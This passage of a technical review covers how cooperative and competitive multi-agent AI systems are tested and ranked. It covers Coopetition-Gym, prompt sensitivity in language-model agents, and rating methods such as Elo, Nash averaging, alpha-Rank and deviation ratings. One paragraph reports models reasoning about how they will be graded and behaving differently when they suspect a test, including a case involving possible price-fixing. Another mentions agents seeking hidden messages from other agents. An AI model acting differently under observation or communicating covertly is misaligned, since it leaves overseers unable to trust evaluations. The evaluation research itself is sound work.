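Pant and Yu's benchmark, Coopetition-Gym, tests how much results depend on the reward. It has 20 environments, each with two to six agents that repeatedly choose how much of a budget to put into cooperation. Researchers can train agents in the same environment under three rewards. The private reward is the agent's own payoff, the cooperative reward is the average of everyone's payoffs, and the integrated reward is the agent's own payoff plus a weighted share of the others'.

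The weights represent how much each party depends on the others. For the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD screens, Pant and Yu give Sony a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff, and Samsung a weight of 0.64 on Sony's. With these weights, the three kinds of reward lead to three different outcomes in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a researcher who tried only one would miss the other two. With private rewards both players defect, and with cooperative rewards both cooperate. With integrated rewards, a player with a weight above 2/3 always cooperates, as shown earlier. Sony's weight is above that threshold and Samsung's is just below it, so Sony cooperates and gets an original payoff of 0, while Samsung defects and gets 5.

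Coopetition-Gym gives up realism to allow this kind of comparison. Its environments are defined by formulas rather than simulated scenes, and many have equilibria that can be calculated exactly. It includes seven programs that compute these equilibria as benchmarks, so researchers can compare agents with the benchmarks as well as with one another. It also includes 101 partners that each contribute a fixed amount, from nothing to everything. Pairing an agent with each of them would show how its behaviour changes as partners become more generous, which a single average can't show.

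Four environments represent real business relationships. For the Samsung–Sony venture, Pant and Yu report a 98.3% match with the historical record on a 60-item comparison. Because they set the environment's parameters from that same history, the match shows that the model can reproduce a known case but doesn't establish that it can predict a new one. They describe the four cases as proof that such relationships can be modelled, and warn against treating them as a representative sample.

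### Threats to validity with language models

Language models are trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons, so they may respond to a familiar story instead of the payoffs they are given. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) illustrates this risk with an accidental result. The researchers put 540 agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro, in groups of four that drew on a shared stock of materials for eight periods.

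In one version of the experiment, each agent started with a reserve of 50, added whatever it withdrew and lost 20 each period. The simulation removed any agent whose reserve ran out, so an agent had to withdraw at least 13.75 per period on average to survive all eight periods. But the simulation granted every request in full, and no agent's withdrawals affected anyone else, so agents faced no dilemma and had nothing to lose by taking more. Even so, between 22% and 32% of the agents in this version ran out, depending on the model.

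Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents were responding to the dilemma described to them rather than to the actual payoffs, but acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations. The agents had been told about a shared stock and may have been unable to discover that restraint was pointless. The experiment is better evidence that a test's description can mislead its designers than that models ignore incentives.

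After the game, each agent stated how much it would withdraw for each amount the others might take. At least 92% of the agents from each model gave the same cooperative type of answer, and none was a free rider, whereas roughly 30% of people are free riders in a different game. If a tester fills a population with language models like these, it may contain no defectors, and the test then can't distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation.

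An agent's choices may also depend on how the game is presented. A tester can rename the actions, list them in a different order or multiply every payoff by ten without changing the game. If the agent's choices change, it is responding to the presentation. The models that mostly chose opera over football may only have been following the order of the options. Xie and colleagues gave every model the same prompt template, which makes the models easier to compare but doesn't by itself show that the ranking would be the same with a different template. They report that their main conclusions held when they checked for sensitivity to the prompt.

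A model may also behave differently because it knows it's in a test, as Opus 4.8 sometimes did when deciding whether to fix prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks what it calls "verbalized metagaming", in which a model considers in its written reasoning how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI warns in the card that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should take the findings on test awareness into account. Measuring verbalized awareness can miss cases, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Partners that are language models may also behave differently in a test.

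Finally, language model partners soon go out of date. Participants in the Concordia contest complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through, which made earlier scores a poor baseline. The same problem arises more slowly as companies release new models. An agent's score can then change although the agent hasn't, as happened with constant defection at the start of this section. Fixed partners keep scores comparable from year to year, but they become less and less like the agents in use. A tester can avoid choosing between the two by reporting one score against a permanent set of scripted partners and another against current models.

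### Mixed-motive tests in system cards

Few developers report how their models treat agents with different interests. In late August 2026, Anderson wrote that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in any system card, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. That card lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the abilities Anthropic tested, which involves getting agents to work together on a task rather than handling conflicting interests. By Anderson's account, system cards therefore contained only one mixed-motive test. He didn't count how many cards included it, and he wrote before the autumn releases.

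The cards published since then give more attention to groups of agents. The GPT-6 Astra card, from September, has a section on unintended communication between agents, including whether a model looks for messages from other agents or responds to those it finds. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, discusses one of the card's alignment sections under the heading "The Anti-Swarm". Tests for unwanted communication address a real danger, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but an agent could pass them by ignoring every other agent it meets. Such a pass would not show whether the agent bargains fairly, keeps agreements or protects itself from exploitation.

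## Ratings and exploitability as summary scores

A test with several kinds of partner produces a table of results. Because most readers want a ranking, researchers often reduce the table to one number per agent or group. Most of these scores were designed for two-player zero-sum games, and some reward the wrong behaviour when both players can gain.

### Exploitability

Exploitability adds up what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response:

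E(π) = Σᵢ [max Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)],

where the maximum is over every policy πᵢ′ that player *i* could use. The total is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

In a two-player zero-sum game, low exploitability limits how badly a policy can do against any opponent. Let x and y be the row and column players' policies, v the value of the game to row, and E the exploitability, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response to the other's current policy. The players' current payoffs cancel out in this sum, so E equals the most row could get against y minus the least x could get against any column policy. Row can always get at least v against y, so x earns at least v − E on average against any opponent. If E is 0.02, for example, x's average payoff is never more than 0.02 below v.

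In a large game nobody can compute the best response, so testers train an opponent to look for it. The opponent's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might gain more.

The guarantee disappears in mixed-motive games. These are the scores for some outcomes of the stag hunt and the one-shot prisoner's dilemma:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
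| Both hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0 |
| Both hunt hare | 3, 3 | 0 |
| One hunts stag, the other hare | 0, 3 | 4 |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0 |

Both pure-strategy equilibria of the stag hunt get a perfect exploitability score of zero, although hunting stag together gives both players a higher payoff than hunting hare. The score also doesn't show that a stag hunter from one equilibrium gets nothing when paired with a hare hunter from the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection scores better than mutual cooperation, although it leaves both players worse off.

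Exploitability measures only what a player could gain by changing its own action, so it leaves out how much players help or harm one another. Suppose we give each player in the prisoner's dilemma 4 extra whenever its co-player defects. Each player's payoff from mutual defection rises from 1 to 5, while the payoff from mutual cooperation stays at 3, so mutual defection is now the best outcome for both. Neither player can gain or lose the extra 4 by changing its own action, so every exploitability score stays the same.

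### Elo

Elo, a rating system that Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each player a single number R. The predicted probability that A beats B is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. After a game, A's rating changes by K(S − P), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is typically 16 or 32. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

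The Elo formula assumes that strength lies on one scale, so the odds must multiply. If A is a 3 to 1 favourite over B, and B is a 3 to 1 favourite over C, then A must be a 9 to 1 favourite over C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule. All three moves get the same rating, so Elo gives rock an even chance against paper, even though paper always wins.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example from Go. One version of AlphaGo, which relied on its policy network, always beat the program Zen. Zen won 60% of its games against a version that relied on its value network, and that version won 70% of its games against the policy version. Elo ranked the policy version first, the value version second and Zen last, so it predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The paper also proposes a multidimensional Elo, which gives each player extra numbers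 to represent cycles, and it predicted all three favourites correctly.

Multidimensional Elo still predicts who wins. In a mixed-motive game, a tester must first turn two payoffs into a win and a loss, and this changes what the agents are playing for. The previous section described a population where 60% of partners play tit-for-tat, 20% always cooperate and 20% always defect. Suppose the player with more points after ten rounds wins the match, and a tie counts as half a win:

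| Agent tested | Average payoff | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant defection | 20.4 | 90% |
| Tit-for-tat | 25.8 | 40% |
| Constant cooperation | 24 | 40% |

Constant defection moves from last place to first. It beats tit-for-tat 14 points to 9, although each would have scored 30 if both had cooperated. Tit-for-tat can't win a match because it never defects more often than its partner. Similarly, in the stag hunt, a hare hunter beats a stag hunter 3 to 0 and never loses.

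This also affects tests of language models. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 games, including one called Bargaining. Over ten rounds, two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens. If the other player rejects a split, both get nothing for that round. The player with more tokens at the end wins. A player who accepts 4 tokens gives its opponent 6 and falls 2 further behind, while refusing forgoes the 4 tokens but leaves the gap unchanged. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers below half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%.

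GPT-4o played better under these rules, but an owner who wanted tokens might have preferred the model that took them. Some of GPT-4o's refusals may also have earned it better offers later, and the win rates don't separate that benefit from the benefit of worsening the opponent's result.

### Nash averaging

A tester can raise an agent's average score, or its Elo rating, by adding copies of an opponent it beats. In the Go example, the policy version wins 65% of its games on average against the other two programs. Adding ten copies of Zen raises this average to 94%, although the policy version hasn't improved.

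Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, prevents this. It works as follows:

1. Put the agents' results against one another into a table.
2. Treat the table as a zero-sum game in which each of two players picks an agent.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium of that game. If there are several, use the one that spreads its probability most evenly.
4. Rate each agent by its expected result against the equilibrium mixture.

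If the payoff in the Go example is the win rate minus one half, the equilibrium assigns probability 0.625 to the value version, 0.25 to Zen and 0.125 to the policy version. Every program breaks even against this mixture, so all three get a rating of 0, which is reasonable for programs that beat each other in a cycle. If the tester adds a copy of Zen, the two copies share the 0.25 and no rating changes.

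This invariance lets a tester include all available data without deciding which agents are too similar. But it also discards information. If most of the opponents an agent will meet play like Zen, its owner would want the rating to reflect that.

The method can also rate agents on tasks, with one player picking the agent and the other picking the task that agent does worst on. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), the ratings may then depend on only a few tasks, and a tester cannot give important tasks more weight.

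Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria have the same value. In the stag hunt, a stag hunter's rating could be 4, 3 or 0, depending on whether the tester uses the stag, mixed-strategy or hare equilibrium.

*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) extended the idea to games of any kind by using correlated equilibria. A tester can get a unique equilibrium by again choosing the most evenly spread one. However, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings* that adding a copy of an agent changes which equilibrium is most evenly spread, so the ratings can change too.

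### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replaced the equilibrium with a simulated process of evolution. The tester again starts with a table, which now lists every player's payoff for every combination of agents. Each player's position in the game has its own population, whose members all use the same agent. Occasionally one member switches to a different agent. The newcomer either dies out or takes over its population, which it does with probability

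ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ))/(1 − e^(−αmΔ)).

Here Δ is how much more the newcomer earns than the agent it would replace, m is the size of the population, and α sets how strongly evolution favours higher payoffs. If Δ is zero, the probability is 1/m. These probabilities determine how often the system moves from one combination of agents to another. Each combination's score is the share of time the system spends there in the long run.

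α-Rank can handle any number of players and any payoffs. It also gives a single answer when there are several equilibria, because rare newcomers eventually move the system out of each one. In the stag hunt, with a population of 50 and α = 0.1, a hare hunter takes over a population of stag hunters about once in 1,400 attempts, when the other population hunts stag. A stag hunter takes over in the reverse case about once in 9 million. The system therefore spends more than 99.9% of its time with both populations hunting hare, and α-Rank puts the worse equilibrium first.

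Log-linear learning, as described earlier, also favors the safer equilibrium. The score measures how well a combination of agents resists newcomers. This is useful if owners will keep replacing their agents with whatever earns more, but it is a poor guide for a designer who can choose all the agents at once.

Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, applied α-Rank to a cooperative task in which agents with different styles of play colour a graph together. They had to simulate many games for each combination of styles. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes that testers rarely know the exact payoffs and usually have to estimate them from such samples. The number of simulations grows quickly, since filling each position in a five-player game from a pool of ten agents gives 100,000 combinations. According to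 Marris and colleagues, adding a copy of an agent can also change the ratings α-Rank produces.

### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues designed deviation ratings to handle games of any kind and ignore copies too. The method uses the coarse correlated equilibria described earlier, with a mediator that recommends an agent to each player:

1. List every player's payoff for every combination of agents.
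2. For a given set of mediator's probabilities, work out how much a player would gain on average by always using one agent instead of following the recommendations. Do this for each player and each agent.
3. Choose the probabilities that make the largest of these gains as small as possible.
4. Record that gain as the rating of every agent that cannot get below it. Then make the largest of the remaining gains as small as possible, and continue until every agent has a rating.

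The ratings are never above zero, and higher is better. The gains are unique even though several sets of probabilities may produce them, so the tester doesn't have to choose among equilibria. Linear programming can calculate them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. A copied agent has the same gain as the original, and adding it doesn't change the other agents' gains.

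In the stag hunt, the mediator tells both players to hunt stag three quarters of the time and hare otherwise. Following this advice earns 3.75 on average. Always hunting stag and always hunting hare each earn 3, so both get a rating of −0.75. The method avoids α-Rank's preference for hare, but a designer can't see from the ratings that two stag hunters do better than two hare hunters.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection has a deviation rating of 0 and cooperation has a rating of −1. Any rating that is what Marris and colleagues call "dominance preserving" must rate defection at least as high as cooperation, because defection earns more against every co-player. Like exploitability, deviation ratings also fail to change when a player receives a bonus that depends only on what the others do, such as the extra 4 for facing a defector.

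One of the paper's experiments shows that a better equilibrium score doesn't always mean better outcomes. Marris and colleagues started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones, using either deviation ratings or average payoffs to rate them. In a three-player zero-sum poker game, both methods brought the population closer to equilibrium. In Sheriff, a negotiation game with mixed motives, only deviation ratings did, but players' payoffs fell on average by about the same amount under both methods.

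### Rankings as votes

In voting-based evaluation, each task is a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and a voting rule combines the rankings. A tester who compares agents on 57 Atari games, for example, collects 57 votes. The tester doesn't need to put scores from different games on a common scale, which helps when the games use different units. Under some voting rules, adding copies of an agent also doesn't affect how the other agents rank.

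In a mixed-motive test, each partner could count as a vote for the strategy that earns more against it, but the vote would ignore how much more. Suppose 40% of partners play tit-for-tat, 40% always defect and 20% always cooperate. Over ten rounds, constant defection earns 1 point more than tit-for-tat against defectors and 20 more against cooperators, but 16 fewer against tit-for-tat players. Constant defection wins the vote by 60% to 40%, although tit-for-tat earns more on average, 21.6 points compared with 19.6.

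*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines equilibria from rankings alone. Each player ranks its own actions for every combination of the others' actions, and a voting rule picks its best response. This suits situations where people can say which option they prefer but not by how much. In the stag hunt, however, a player would report only that it prefers stag if the other hunts stag and hare if the other hunts hare. These rankings don't show that both players are better off when both hunt stag than when both hunt hare.

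### Evidence in Elo's favour

Elo's theoretical faults often matter less in practice than one might expect. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested Elo's assumptions on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis and human votes comparing language models, and rejected them in every case. Yet in six of the eight, Elo and similar systems that give each player a single rating predicted results better than more flexible methods.

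The reason is that most pairs of players never meet. The tennis data contain about 7,000 players, who form over 24 million possible pairs, but fewer than 200,000 matches. A method that estimates a separate win rate for each pair therefore has very little data per pair. Its prediction error was 0.682, hardly better than the 0.693 from guessing 50% every time, while Elo's was 0.624. The data for the card game Hearthstone contain only 27 competitors, with thousands of games each, and there the more flexible methods did better.

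In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) likewise found that Elo reliably recovers a ranking from limited data. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer method based on voting, matched Elo on artificial data and did significantly better on results from Atari games.

Neither study tests mixed motives. Tang and colleagues used matches that end in a win and a loss or in a draw, and the Atari agents in the other study don't interact. These results support using Elo when the only goal is to predict who is likely to win or score higher.

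In SocialGym, the set of 22 games that includes Bargaining, He and colleagues ran 4,588 games among ten models, most of them small or old by now, and found a stable ranking. When they rated each model separately against strong, middling and weak opponents, its rating changed by only 8 points on average. In 21 of 25 comparisons, a model's win rate against a group of opponents was within 2 percentage points of the Elo prediction. A random fifth of the games produced nearly the same overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.94.

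The Elo ratings cover only the 18 games that He and colleagues class as competitive. They leave out the stag hunt, a public goods game, Battle of the Sexes (another name for Bach or Stravinsky) and Centipede, a game of trust. For these four, He and colleagues report the share of comparisons in which a model outscored another player. Four players who always hunt stag together would all score 0%, because they always tie. Two models did score 0% in the stag hunt, and readers can't tell from that figure alone whether they cooperated perfectly or failed completely. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure describes relative results and not joint success.

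The competitive set includes some mixed-motive games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Bargaining, but scores them by who finishes ahead. Games of hidden roles, in which one team tries to find the members of another, make up 43% of the rated matches and largely determine the overall ranking. A ranking based on them alone has a correlation of 0.96 with the overall one. For the two economic games, Bargaining and a card-trading game, the correlation is 0.04, so an agent's overall rating is almost no guide to how it negotiates.

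The stability across opponents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because He and colleagues grouped opponents by strength, not by willingness to cooperate. Scoring by wins can also make a ranking stable by itself. In the previous section, a change of partners moved constant defection from first place to last, but the same change leaves its win rate at 90% and the other two agents' win rates at 40%.
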